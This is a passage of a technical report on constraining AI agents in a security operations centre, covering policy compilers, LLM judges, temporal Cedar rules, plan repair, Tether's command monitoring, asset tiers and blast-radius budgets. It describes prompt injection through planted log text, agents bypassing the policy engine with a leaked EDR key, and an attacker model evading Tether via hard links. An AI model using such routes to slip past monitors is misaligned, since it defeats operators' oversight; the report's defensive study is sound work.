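Yu and colleagues studied the errors in such translations more closely. Their compiler, NOMOS, splits a policy into clauses and asks a language model to turn each one into a rule. The model can use only conditions from a fixed list that people have already written code for. The model translates the policy five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that appear in most attempts.

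Before this vote, the compiler checks whether each rule can work with the available tools. It repaired or rejected 36.7% of the 79 draft rules for an airline's customer service agent and 13.2% of the 53 for a retailer's. One retail rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have started. In a SOC, a rule that required evidence before every tool call would likewise block the tool that collects evidence. When the researchers switched off all the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

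Other errors appear only when the rules are applied to actual tasks. A telecoms policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time staff should send one. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations in which an unrestricted agent had completed the customer's request. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations. A SOC could test its rules the same way, using past containment actions that analysts later judged correct.

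The researchers evaluated the finished policies using a separate set of rules written by people. The share of the agent's changes to bookings and orders that broke one of these rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353 but completed slightly more tasks, because many of the blocked changes had been mistakes.

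The hand-written rules also contained errors. One airline clause bans changes to basic economy flights, but another lets these passengers upgrade their cabin. The compiled and hand-written rules both blocked cabin upgrades along with flight changes, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake. Yu and colleagues found it only after a language model reviewed the refusals. They also had to correct the hand-written retail rules, which had missed two types of violation.

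The agent completed 42.8% of its tasks under the hand-written airline rules and 47.6% under the compiled rules. The test was too small to show that the two methods are equally good in general. The compiled rules also required a good deal of manual work because people had to define and program the 34 available conditions. For the firm's short list of containment actions, writing the rules by hand and using a model to look for missing clauses may be simpler.

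### Rules or a second model as judge

A fixed rule tests only the conditions someone wrote down. A second language model could instead read the whole case and judge whether the action complies with the policy.

Yu and colleagues built such a judge and compared it with their compiled rules. The judge needed 347 model calls over 250 simulated conversations, and the average conversation took 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3. If the judge caused all of the delay, each decision took about 11 seconds, which is long compared with Blackpoint's fastest reported containment time of 21 seconds. The compiled rules took about 3 millionths of a second per decision. Cedar usually takes less than a thousandth of a second, according to developers cited in AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*.

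Rules also give the same answer whenever they get the same request and facts. The quality of a judge depends on the model behind it. The agent completed about as many tasks with the first judge model as it did under the rules, but when a locally run model replaced that judge, the share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts was 16%, compared with 32% under the rules.

A model takes context into account better than rules do. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review a sample of changes that their hand-written rules had already assessed, and its assessments differed from the rules' in 77 of 159 cases.

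| Reason for the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| The policy's wording allowed both readings | 43 |
| The model got a fact wrong | 30 |
| The rules missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

In four of its factual errors, the model treated a booking made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. A rule that uses the correct time does not make this mistake. Most of the ambiguous cases depended on whether one "yes" from a customer covered several changes or only the next one, which the policy's owner should decide. But when the model read the full policy, it also flagged 14 changes under clauses that nobody had turned into rules.

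Claude Sonnet 4.5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones probably make fewer such errors. In tests by Lin and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 judged at least 96% of proposed actions correctly. But rules are still needed with a better model, because a model that judges actions from the logs also reads any text an attacker has planted in them.

A SOC can use both the rules and the judge, as long as the judge can block or escalate actions that the rules allow but can't approve actions that they forbid. An attacker who fools the judge then still can't get around the rules. AgentCore Policy supports a version of this, because a rule can take into account a score from a separate filter that looks for prompt attacks. Adding a judge causes more delay and some unnecessary escalations, so the firm might use one for servers but not for ordinary workstations.

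### How written policy fails

When a policy grants a broad permission, a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. In the retail test by Yu and colleagues, 21 of the 40 remaining violations fell under two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules, including one about where to send refunds. The compiler had produced draft rules from only 8 of the policy's 12 sections. The firm's policy has a similar gap because it lets any analyst on duty isolate a workstation with an alert, even the one that runs the monthly payroll. Ranking machines by asset criticality can close such gaps without a separate rule for every machine.

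A complete policy can still allow an unwise action. The banking rules in the same study let the agent pay anyone the customer had paid before. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent followed the attacker's instruction to make a payment but sent the money to one of these recipients, and the engine allowed it. With another model, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks, and the payments totalled $41,250. In the firm, a false alert that an attacker triggers about a healthy workstation would meet the policy's evidence requirement, so the engine would allow the workstation to be isolated.

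The engine has no effect on calls that bypass it. AWS limits its claims to traffic that goes through the gateway, and Shi and colleagues warn that Progent cannot control an agent's built-in tools when it runs as a separate proxy. If an engineer leaves a key for the EDR software in a file on the model's server, a model with tools for reading files and sending web requests could use the key to isolate DC-01 without going through the engine. The firm should therefore configure the EDR software to accept requests only from the program that runs approved actions. It can test this by sending a request from the model's server directly to the EDR software to isolate a spare laptop.

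Strict policies also block needed work. Millstone and colleagues tested their engine on simulated ticketing systems and measured how often protected data reached the agent or appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. The engine cut that rate from 57.6% to 0.2%, but it also cut the share of requests that the agents fulfilled, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of the lost work had been unsafe. When the researchers counted only work that was both useful and safe, the agents' success rate was about 22 percentage points higher with the engine.

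How much a written policy lowers an agent's success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Yu and colleagues wrote policies that let an agent act mainly on targets the user had named. With no attack under way, the agent's success rate fell from 75.0% to 70.0% on travel tasks and from 90.5% to 14.3% on workplace messaging tasks. The drop was larger for messaging because people often ask an agent to read something and then act on a name or link it finds there. Investigating an incident is more like the messaging tasks. The model starts with WS-114 and may discover a third infected machine in the logs, so a rule that allowed only machines named by the analyst would stop it from containing the attack. It makes more sense for the SOC to accept machines from trusted log fields or escalate the request.

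Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off a policy if it blocks too much. To avoid this, the SOC can review the log of refusals regularly and give analysts a way to act by hand when the policy is wrong.

### What formal analysis can prove

Cedar leaves out loops and other features that make programs hard to analyse, so software can turn a policy into mathematical formulas and prove statements about every possible request, instead of testing a sample. It can show whether two policies are equivalent, whether a rule has no effect, or whether a change grants new permissions, according to AWS's description of the Cedar Analysis toolkit.

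Suppose an engineer edits the firm's permission, replacing `resource.kind == "workstation"` with `resource.kind != "domain_controller"`. Both versions cover the same machines today, because the firm has only these two kinds. The analysis would still report that the new policy is more permissive, because it also covers any other kind of machine the firm adds later. If the firm bought a mail server, any analyst on duty could isolate it as soon as it had an alert. The analysis cannot determine whether the firm wants this.

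Hicks explains in *Cedar* that Cedar's developers also proved security properties of a mathematical model of the engine and ran millions of automated tests to check that the real code behaves like the model. This is good evidence that the engine will apply a policy as written, but the policy itself could still be wrong.

A proof about the policy's rules doesn't show that the facts they use are correct. If the inventory lists the domain controller DC-01 as a workstation, the engine will correctly apply a sound policy and still allow the machine to be isolated. The proof also assumes that every call goes through the engine.

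Adding rules that depend on earlier actions makes formal analysis harder. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not work on such rules, so AWS put the rules in a separate language. A SOC that requires the model to collect evidence before isolating a machine would have to test that rule on example sequences, including some where several calls arrive at once.

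## Checking the order and completeness of a plan

A policy engine that checks one request at a time can approve every step of a bad plan. Suppose the invented firm adds `restore_host` to its catalogue, which wipes a computer and reinstalls it from a clean image. The model proposes restoring WS-114 and then collecting evidence from it. The firm's policy permits both actions on a workstation, so the engine allows both. But restoring WS-114 first erases its disk, including any traces that could have shown whether an attacker used it to log in to DC-01.

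A plan can also fail because it leaves out a necessary step. If the model proposes only collecting evidence and resetting the user's password, WS-114 stays connected to the suspicious address, and the engine can't prevent this because it can only refuse actions that the model requests.

Other kinds of agent have the same problem. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the example of an agent that places a series of orders, each too small to need approval, while nothing tracks the total.

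### Three types of rule

The system in *SOCpilot* checks a whole plan before an analyst reads it. The model returns a list of actions from a catalogue and cannot run any of them. A program then compares the list with three types of rule and repairs it.

| Rule type | What the program checks | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| `mandatory` | Whether the plan includes an action that certain telemetry requires | Insert the action |
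| `prohibit_before` | Whether a required step comes before an action that changes the machine | Insert the step before that action |
| `require_approval` | Whether the incident record contains approval for an action that needs it | Remove the action, or hold it for a person |

The study's policy had four rules. One required isolating a machine when the telemetry showed a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker a command line on the machine. Another required collecting evidence before restoring a machine. The other two required approval for restoring a machine and for isolating one.

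Suppose a model's plan contains only `restore_host`, and the record shows neither a reverse shell nor an approval. The program makes three passes.

| Pass | Plan afterwards | Violation recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mandatory actions | `restore_host` | None |
| 2. Order | `collect_forensics`, `restore_host` | Evidence step missing |
| 3. Approval | `collect_forensics` | Restoration not approved |

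The repaired plan complies with the policy, but it no longer contains the one action the model recommended.

The program repeats the second pass until the order is right, because an inserted step may have its own prerequisite. It rejects circular rules, such as two actions that must each come before the other.

The fixed order of passes could remove a mandatory action if another rule requires approval for it. If the telemetry showed a reverse shell, the first pass would insert `isolate_host`. Without an approval on record, the third pass would remove it, and the attacker would stay connected. This never happened in the study because none of its incidents contained a reverse shell. A SOC with both rules should approve isolation in advance for such cases or have the program alert a person immediately.

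### 200 incidents from one SOC

The researchers tested the program on 200 closed incidents from a financial-sector SOC. Most involved malware (76) or suspicious activity (73). They chose incidents with usable records and a mix of types, so the set is not a random sample.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote two plans per incident, one with the policy in the prompt and one without, for a total of 800 plans. The five available actions were collecting forensic evidence, isolating a machine, resetting administrator credentials, blocking an outgoing address and restoring a machine.

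| Model | Policy in the prompt | Plans with a violation | Average share of the analysts' actions in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 36% | 75.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 87% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 54% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 47% | 74.0% |

Adding the policy to the prompt made GPT-5.2 slightly more compliant and Claude Sonnet 4.6 much less compliant. The study does not establish why. The rules about restoration may have led Claude to treat restoration as part of a complete plan. The answer format may also have contributed, because the models could not express a condition such as "restore this machine once someone approves" in a bare list of actions.

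Every action in the stored plans was in the catalogue, so a catalogue check would have found nothing wrong, but the rule-checking program changed 56% of the plans. It removed 466 unapproved actions, 431 of them restorations and 35 isolations. When the researchers repeated the whole test three times, the number of restorations removed stayed between 422 and 435.

These results are good evidence that a policy in the prompt is an unreliable control, at least for these two models. They are weaker evidence about the order of steps, because only the approval rules activated. The models never proposed restoring a machine before collecting evidence. In a separate check, the researchers ran 18 candidate rules over the same incidents, and 17 of the rules activated. This shows that the software can insert and reorder steps, but it doesn't show how often models get the order wrong.

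The analysts' own actions contained no violations, but the comparison favours them, and the result doesn't show that they always asked for permission. The researchers used keyword rules to match the analysts' recorded tasks to actions in the catalogue. They had no approval logs, so they used the same rules to supply the approvals. No task matched restoration, so the analysts could not have broken the rule about it.

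The researchers also report that the repairs never removed a step that the analysts had taken. This is probably because isolation always needed approval, and the program treated a proposed isolation as approved if it matched one the analysts had carried out. It removed only isolations with no match. During a live incident, there is no record yet of what the analysts will do, so the same rule could remove an isolation that later proves necessary.

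Removing an action makes a plan compliant but may not improve the outcome. Nobody ran the plans, and some of the 431 restorations might have been the right response.

In 515 cases, a model's plan left out an administrator password reset that the analysts had carried out, and the program did not add it because no rule made it mandatory. The models in SecRespond also left necessary repairs out of their plans. A SOC could look for steps that its rules should make mandatory by comparing the models' plans with what its analysts did in past incidents.

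### Removing a step or holding it for a person

The main SOCpilot results use removal because it gives the clearest record. The researchers also calculated what would happen if the program kept the 466 actions and marked them as waiting for approval. The plans included as many of the analysts' steps as with removal, but also more actions the analysts had not taken.

Holding an action for approval is usually better than deleting it when someone has the power to approve it. If the program deleted a proposal to isolate DC-01, the head of the SOC might never learn that the model had recommended it. Deletion makes more sense for actions that nobody is allowed to approve. Holding actions creates extra work, since 56% of the plans in the study would have produced at least one request for approval.

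Removing or holding one step can make the rest of a plan dangerous. Suppose the model proposes collecting evidence from WS-114, an isolated computer, then restoring it and reconnecting it with `release_host`. If the program removes or holds the unapproved restoration but still runs the last step, it reconnects an infected computer. The five actions in the study did not include reconnection, so the researchers could not have encountered this problem.

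The firm therefore needs a rule that a compromised machine must be restored before anyone reconnects it. Its program also has to check the plan again after the approval pass, and should hold any step that depends on a held action. If two rules keep undoing each other's repairs, the program should stop and pass the plan to an analyst.

### Rules that remember earlier events

This kind of check needs a complete plan, but an agent usually chooses each step after getting the result of the last one. In that case, the policy engine has to keep a record of what the agent has already done.

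In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can do this. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the policy engine records a request event when it allows a call, a response event when the tool finishes successfully, and an error event when the engine denies the call or the tool fails.

This illustrative rule blocks restoration unless the same machine's evidence is safe.

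```
// Illustrative rule for the invented firm
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"restore_host",
  resource
)
unless temporal {
  formerly within 24h Action::"collect_evidence"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.host_id: context.input.host_id,
    output.complete: true
  }
};
```

In Amazon's service, `resource` is the gateway that the calls pass through, so the rule compares machines by `host_id`. The last condition requires the collection script to report that it saved everything, because a script can finish without an error and still produce an empty file.

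| Earlier events in the session | Effect on a request to restore WS-114 |
|---|---|
| None | Deny |
| Evidence collection from WS-114 is still running | Deny |
| Evidence collection from WS-260 is complete | Deny |
| Evidence collection from WS-114 is complete | This rule no longer blocks it, but the request still needs a permission |

The rule is a prohibition because one matching permission is enough to allow a request. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) shows how easy this is to get wrong. Its example is an investment agent that must use a fresh market price and stay below a spending cap. Both requirements are written as permissions, so if they were loaded together, a trade with a fresh price could go through even above the cap. Another rule is meant to withdraw the agent's trading rights after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser,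 but as published it grants them only when there has been no such contact. The firm would have to catch such mistakes by testing, without Cedar's formal analysis.

A rule that checks the order of steps should match the response to the earlier step rather than the request. If the rule for WS-114 matched the request, the agent could start wiping the disk while the evidence was still copying. A rule that enforces a limit should count requests instead. InfoQ describes an AWS example in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive at once under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has finished, but one that adds up requests denies the third.

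### What the engine has to store

To apply the restoration rule, the engine must store the action, machine, result, time and session of each evidence collection. Someone who could add a false event to this record could bypass the rule without changing the policy.

Two limits of Amazon's service would affect a SOC. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition can check only the previous 24 hours, but recovery from an incident can take weeks. If the firm collected evidence on Monday and tried to restore the machine on Wednesday, the rule would block it. To avoid this, the firm could keep its own permanent record of saved evidence and have a tool confirm it shortly before the restoration. Adding or changing a history rule also ends every active session, so an engineer who edits the policy during an incident loses the engine's record of the steps already taken.

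AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that the calling program chooses the session's identifier, and that a new session starts with no history. The restoration rule is still safe, because without that history it denies the request. But a rule that blocks an action after some earlier event would no longer block it in a new session. The firm's program should therefore derive the identifier from the incident number and never let the model choose it.

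The service also keeps separate histories for different users, even if they use the same identifier. If one analyst's session collects the evidence and a colleague on the next shift requests the restoration, the engine finds no record of the collection in the colleague's history. The firm could handle this with the same confirmation tool.

Remembering events does not let the engine detect missing steps, because it only makes a decision when a request arrives. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's roadmap includes rules about what must eventually happen. *Sapien* (2026) has a similar gap. Its policies describe permitted sequences, and the engine allows a call if the steps so far could be the start of one, so an agent that stops halfway has not broken a rule.

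A SOC that writes its workflows in advance can also check them before they run. The software in *Agentproof* (2026) does this, and its rules can require one action to follow another. If an agent chooses its own steps, the SOC could block it from closing the incident until the infected machine is isolated. A timer could then alert an analyst if the incident stayed open too long.

Engineers can also prove that an engine applies such rules as defined. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes another policy language for agents and includes a machine-checked proof that the evaluator returns "true" exactly when the recorded history satisfies the rule.

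### Why a general shell weakens these rules

Rules about order rely on each tool doing what its name suggests. If the firm had kept `run_command`, the model could wipe WS-114 with a command, and the engine would record only a `run_command` event, so the rule about `restore_host` would never apply. Searching the command's text for suspicious words would not help much, because the command might start a script that does the wiping.

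*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), designed for coding agents, bases its rules on what a command does instead of its name or text. It runs each command against a disposable layer over the file system, holds any outgoing network requests, and records which files the command reads and writes and where it tries to connect. It translates this activity into general actions such as "copy" or "upload" and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows every action, Tether saves the file changes and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

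Tether also labels each file and the agent's working memory, whereas Dogwood stores a list of events. In one example, an agent is allowed to upload a status report but not a confidential inventory. It uploads the report successfully, then copies the inventory into it, and Tether labels the report as sensitive. When the agent runs the same upload command again, Tether blocks it.

The label follows the data through any number of copies, whereas, according to Sistla and colleagues, rules based on event histories can trace data through only a fixed number of steps.

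The researchers replayed 344 recorded attacks and 1,590 ordinary runs from two tests of coding agents. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reviews each command.

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Ordinary runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 89.2% | 3.5% |

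As in SOCpilot, putting the policy in a model's instructions had mixed effects. The reviewing model raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. It did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues count 28.2% of runs on one test and 22.1% on the other as needing a judgement about content, such as whether a permitted code change is malicious. No monitor of this kind can make that judgement. Tether can block background programs and database connections, but it cannot yet follow what happens inside them. The researchers also refined the policy using runs from the same tests, so it might do worse on new tasks.

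Sistla and colleagues proved that their policy guarantees seven safety properties for sequences of any length, such as never sending secret data to an outside server. The proofs assume that Tether translates each command's activity correctly. The researchers had another model try to get past Tether, and that model found gaps in the tracing, including one involving hard links, which give the same file a second name. As they fixed these gaps over three versions, the attacks' success rate fell from 40% to 0%.

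Tether would probably raise more false alarms in a SOC, because an agent investigating an attack would often run text searches across the whole disk. Commands like these caused 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms. They open secret files along with all the others, and Tether has to count those files as read by the agent.

The current version also could not easily check containment actions. An agent using a shell would isolate or release WS-114 by sending an encrypted request to the EDR console. Tether decrypts such requests only for simulated services, so it would detect that the agent had contacted the console but not whether the agent had requested isolation or release. A call to `isolate_host` gives the policy engine that information directly.

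AWS has since released Strands Box, which applies Dogwood's rules to agents that run shell commands. Sistla and colleagues note that it controls only its built-in shell and Python, not arbitrary programs. If the firm's model needs a shell to examine evidence, a separate machine with copies of the logs and no access to the EDR console is safer.

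## Asset criticality and limits on blast radius

The invented firm's policy protects its domain controllers but not the workstation that runs the monthly payroll. To cover every important machine, the firm can rank its systems and accounts by asset criticality, meaning how much harm follows if one stops working, and write rules that refer to the rank.

### Ranking systems and accounts

The firm might use three tiers.

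| Tier | Examples | What software may do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Domain controllers, the EDR console, backup servers, administrators' accounts | Collect evidence and block selected connections |
| 1 | Payroll, email and file servers, and the accounts their software uses | Actions that expire within an hour |
| 2 | Ordinary workstations and staff accounts | Isolate or disable, up to an hourly limit |

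Ranks such as "low" and "high" are less precise than amounts of money but much easier to supply. *Survivor* (2019), which describes an intrusion response system, uses them because it assumes that organisations lack accurate asset values and records of past intrusions. The paper acknowledges that people may assign these ranks inaccurately.

A machine's rank should reflect the services that depend on it. *Efficient attack countermeasure selection accounting for recovery and action costs* (2019) uses a model in which only the services that people use directly have a value of their own. A database behind them matters because they fail without it. By this reasoning, the payroll workstation and the account that the payroll software uses to log in both belong in Tier 1, even though the workstation looks like any other office computer.

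Software can suggest many of the ranks. *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity* (Fenigshtein, 2025) says that Microsoft's security products identify critical machines automatically from their roles. This works well for a domain controller, which behaves the same way in every company, but software may not recognise a payroll workstation that matters for only two days a month, whereas the head of payroll would. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* argues that the SOC should not decide alone which machines automation must never isolate, because that is a business decision.

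Business owners of systems have an incentive to rank them all as critical, since that protects them from outages caused by automated responses. But software can then do much less on those systems without a person's approval, which slows the response. To discourage this, the firm could require the owner of each Tier 0 system to name someone who will answer the phone at night. The model must not be able to change the ranks, whoever sets them.

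An asset's importance also varies with time. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) borrows an idea from the regulation of self-driving cars, where a manufacturer declares the conditions in which the car may drive itself. The equivalent for a security agent specifies the kinds of asset it may act on, when it may act, the sensitivity of the data involved and the permitted responses. During planned maintenance, or when information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the agent may only give advice.

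One scenario from Kang and colleagues shows why the time matters. An agent detects files being renamed in bulk on an important server, which is typical of ransomware, and isolates the server, so customers lose a service. But the renaming was part of an approved data migration. The agent could not have learned about the migration from a list of critical servers. They analysed this case on paper and did not test a working system.

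### Unknown machines and out-of-date records

The firm should treat a machine with no rank as Tier 0. If the machine turns out to be an ordinary laptop, an analyst has wasted a few minutes. But if the software assumes that a new domain controller is a laptop, employees might be unable to log in.

This default has a drawback, because the unknown machine may belong to the attacker. Microsoft Defender, a suite of security software, stopped an attack on a medical research lab in August 2023. Microsoft reports that the attackers were working from a device that Defender did not manage. *Automatic attack disruption* (Sharon, 2025) describes a feature that Microsoft later added for such cases. When Defender identifies an unmanaged device's address as malicious, the machines it manages block all traffic to and from that address.

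The two approaches are compatible if "treat as Tier 0" means that a person decides quickly, not that the SOC leaves the machine alone. While that person investigates, the software could block the unknown machine's connections to the domain controllers and backup servers. That would hinder an attacker and do limited harm if the machine is legitimate.

A wrong rank is harder to notice than a missing one. An employee may have started running a shared database on a workstation, or a retired domain controller may have become a test machine that still has Tier 0 protection. The firm can date each rank and treat old ranks as missing. It can also compare the inventory with network traffic, since a machine listed as a workstation that answers login requests from 400 other computers is probably a domain controller.

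When a machine's traffic doesn't match its rank, the software should report the mismatch to an analyst rather than change the rank based on traffic alone. An attacker who controls WS-114 could make it behave like a server to gain the protection of a higher tier.

### When containment is worth its cost

Whether to isolate a machine depends on how likely it is that an attacker has compromised it and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the probability of compromise, L the loss if the machine is compromised and the SOC does nothing, and C the loss from the outage if the machine is healthy and the SOC isolates it.

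Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. Isolating the machine has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Isolation is therefore the better choice when

(1 − p) × C < p × L,

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L).

This assumes that isolation prevents the whole loss. It also leaves out the cost of the outage when the machine is compromised, because the SOC would have to take it offline anyway. If the firm includes that cost, the threshold becomes C / L, which is almost the same when L is much larger than C.

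The numbers below are invented. Isolating DC-01 would be highly disruptive because some of the firm's software can log in only through that server, although the other two domain controllers would take over most of its work.

| | WS-114 | DC-01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless outage, C | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss if the SOC does nothing, L | $99,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Threshold, C / (C + L) | 1% | 10% |
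| Probability of compromise on current evidence | 60% | 5% |
| Better choice | Isolate | Do not isolate |

The threshold depends on the ratio between the cost of isolating a host and the cost of leaving it connected if it is compromised. DC-01 costs 200 times as much to isolate as WS-114, but its threshold is only ten times as high because a compromised domain controller is also much more dangerous than a compromised workstation.

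Taken literally, a 1% threshold means that the firm should accept isolating 99 workstations needlessly to stop one attack. Few SOCs would tolerate that. Employees would lose trust in the system and find ways around it. The formula also leaves out the option of investigating first. Waiting makes sense if an analyst can find out in five minutes whether WS-114 is infected and the attacker is unlikely to do much in that time.

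The probability is the hardest number to obtain. A language model can generate an estimate, but text planted in the logs might change it. Counting how many past alerts of the same type were real attacks is safer. If 12 of the last 20 were real, 60% is a reasonable estimate, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be 40% or 80%.

Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, calculated a threshold using figures from the 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, a casino company. They set the cost of containment at $15 million and the expected loss at $92.58 million, and estimated from a standard vulnerability score that an attack would succeed with probability 0.739. They contain the threat when the expected loss exceeds the cost of containment, so their threshold is

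15 / (0.739 × 92.58) = 0.219.

The threshold is precise but depends heavily on its inputs. The annual expected loss already includes the 0.739 probability, so the calculation applies it twice. Applying it once gives a threshold of 0.162. The $15 million also equals the estimated ransom that Caesars Entertainment, another casino company, paid after a similar attack, and a ransom is a poor measure of what it costs to disconnect a network. A SOC can still use the method, but it should test whether the decision changes across a range of costs.

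### Why a flat ban on critical machines can be wrong

Forbidding all automated action on DC-01 prevents mistaken isolation, but it also blocks isolation when the server is probably compromised. At a 5% probability of compromise, the ban costs the firm nothing, because isolating the server would be a mistake. Suppose the EDR software then reports that a program on DC-01 is copying the firm's password database, and the probability rises to 70%. The expected loss is now $1,260,000 from doing nothing and $60,000 from isolating the server. If nobody is available to make an exception, the ban costs the firm an average of $1.2 million.

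Fenigshtein describes an attack on a company that had Defender on some of its domain controllers and another vendor's EDR software on others. Defender stopped the attack on the first group, but the attackers encrypted the second. Microsoft chose to publish this case, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, it shows that a domain controller can also go out of service when defenders leave it alone.

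Instead of isolating the server or doing nothing, the firm could block only the kinds of connection that attackers use to move between machines and let DC-01 keep checking passwords. Suppose this partial containment costs $10,000 if DC-01 is healthy and prevents 80% of the loss if it is compromised. The table shows the firm's average savings compared with doing nothing.

| Probability that DC-01 is compromised | Full isolation | Partial containment |
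|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$100,000 | $62,500 |
| 20% | $200,000 | $280,000 |
| 70% | $1,200,000 | $1,005,000 |

Partial containment becomes worthwhile at about 0.7%, and full isolation becomes the better choice at about 35%. With these numbers, the firm should have blocked some of DC-01's connections when it knew only about the suspicious login.

### Measuring blast radius

The rank of a target does not show how much harm a particular action would do. Collecting evidence from a domain controller disrupts almost nothing, while disabling an obscure account may stop several services. A simple measure of an action's blast radius, the disruption it would cause if it were wrong, adds up everything that depends on the target:

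blast radius = sum of (weight of each dependent service × share of that service lost).

The firm might give a workstation a weight of 1, staff scheduling 50, payroll 100 and the login service 1,000. The account `svc-hr` belongs to the software that runs payroll and scheduling, not to a person.

| Action | What depends on the target | Calculation | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate WS-114 | One employee's workstation | 1 × 1 | 1 |
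| Disable `svc-hr` | All of payroll and half of staff scheduling | 100 × 1 + 50 × 0.5 | 125 |
| Block 10.20.4.0/24, a range of 256 addresses | 180 workstations, and a tenth of logins because DC-03 is in the range | 180 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.1 | 280 |

Disabling one account does 125 times as much damage as isolating one workstation, though each action has only one target. The firm's catalogue does not let the model block an address range, but an analyst who wants to block one by hand could see the same calculation first.

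The sum should include each service only once, even if the action affects it in several ways. The 2019 countermeasure study counts only the services that people use, which helps avoid counting payroll once for its database and again for its web page.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a similar sum in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* for a language model that repairs faults in online services. They count every service within three steps of the target, because effects further away made up less than 2% of the damage in a pilot study. They estimate the share lost by simulating the action and measuring how much of the time each service is much slower or returns many more errors.

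Cai and colleagues weight each service by how many requests it receives. This is reasonable for a social network like the one in their tests, but a SOC should set the weights by hand, because some services that receive few requests, such as a hospital's emergency alarm, matter a great deal.

The calculation also requires a complete list of dependencies. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* warns that isolating a server that runs its Hyper-V software also cuts off every virtual machine on it. If the inventory lists those virtual machines as independent computers, the calculated blast radius will be far too low.

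### A limit on total disruption

A rule that checks each isolation separately can allow too many in total. If a faulty EDR update labels all 2,000 of a firm's workstations as infected, each isolation has a blast radius of 1, but isolating them all stops the firm's work. An action budget limits how much disruption automated actions may cause in a given period without a person's approval.

Suppose the firm allows 10 automatic isolations an hour. If the alerts come from the faulty update, the cap limits the damage to 10 workstations while someone investigates. At $1,000 each, that costs $10,000 instead of $2 million.

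In a real outbreak, the same cap helps the attacker. Suppose malware has infected 40 workstations, and each one that stays connected infects another every hour.

| Time | Infected workstations still connected | Isolated by the software | Left connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| After 1 hour | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| After 2 hours | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| After 3 hours | 180 | 10 | 170 |

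Without a cap, the software could have isolated all 40 machines within minutes, but the cap makes containment slower than the spread of the infection. When the software reaches the cap, it should therefore call a person instead of just making the remaining machines wait. If a manager answers within 10 minutes, confirms the outbreak and raises the limit for this incident, about 34 machines will be waiting instead of 30. The firm has accepted this small delay in a real attack to avoid most of the damage from a false alarm.

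When the budget is short, the software should first isolate machines that are spreading the infection or that an administrator has recently used. If it takes alerts in the order they arrive, an attacker could use up the budget by triggering alerts on 10 unimportant machines before starting the real attack. Isolations by analysts should not count towards the automatic limit, or busy staff might use it up and leave the SOC without its fastest tool.

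A budget based on blast radius avoids some of these problems. With 100 points an hour, the software could isolate all 40 infected workstations using 40 points. Disabling `svc-hr` would take 125 points, so it would always require approval. However, false alarms could do more damage, because the faulty update could now take 100 workstations offline instead of 10.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a similar budget for systems in which one AI agent gives work to others. Each resource has a fixed score between 0 and 1, which the software deducts from the budget before an action runs. An agent that receives work also inherits the record of what has already been deducted, so passing a task down a chain does not create a new budget. The paper's proof covers a single chain. Several agents running side by side in a SOC need one shared counter, or each could use the same remaining points.

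The firm should apply the hourly cap to the previous 60 minutes, because a counter that resets on the hour would allow 10 isolations at 1:59 and another 10 at 2:00. It also needs a separate limit on how many machines are isolated at once. Otherwise, the software could take 240 offline in a day without exceeding its hourly cap.

### Keeping logins and monitoring reachable

Some combinations of actions are dangerous even when the total disruption is within budget. The firm can work without one of its three domain controllers for an afternoon, but if it loses all three, nobody can log in, including the people who would repair the damage.

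Before each action, the software should check that certain services would still work afterwards. The firm might require at least two reachable domain controllers, a working DNS server (which translates computer names into addresses), a connection to the EDR console, and one usable administrator account. The list should also include the system that sends approval requests, because approvers cannot respond if they are cut off from it.

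This check has to count actions that are already under way. If requests to isolate DC-01 and DC-02 arrive together and the software assesses them separately, each appears to leave two domain controllers running, but isolating both would leave only one. The software should assess such requests one at a time and treat the first server as offline as soon as it approves that server's isolation.

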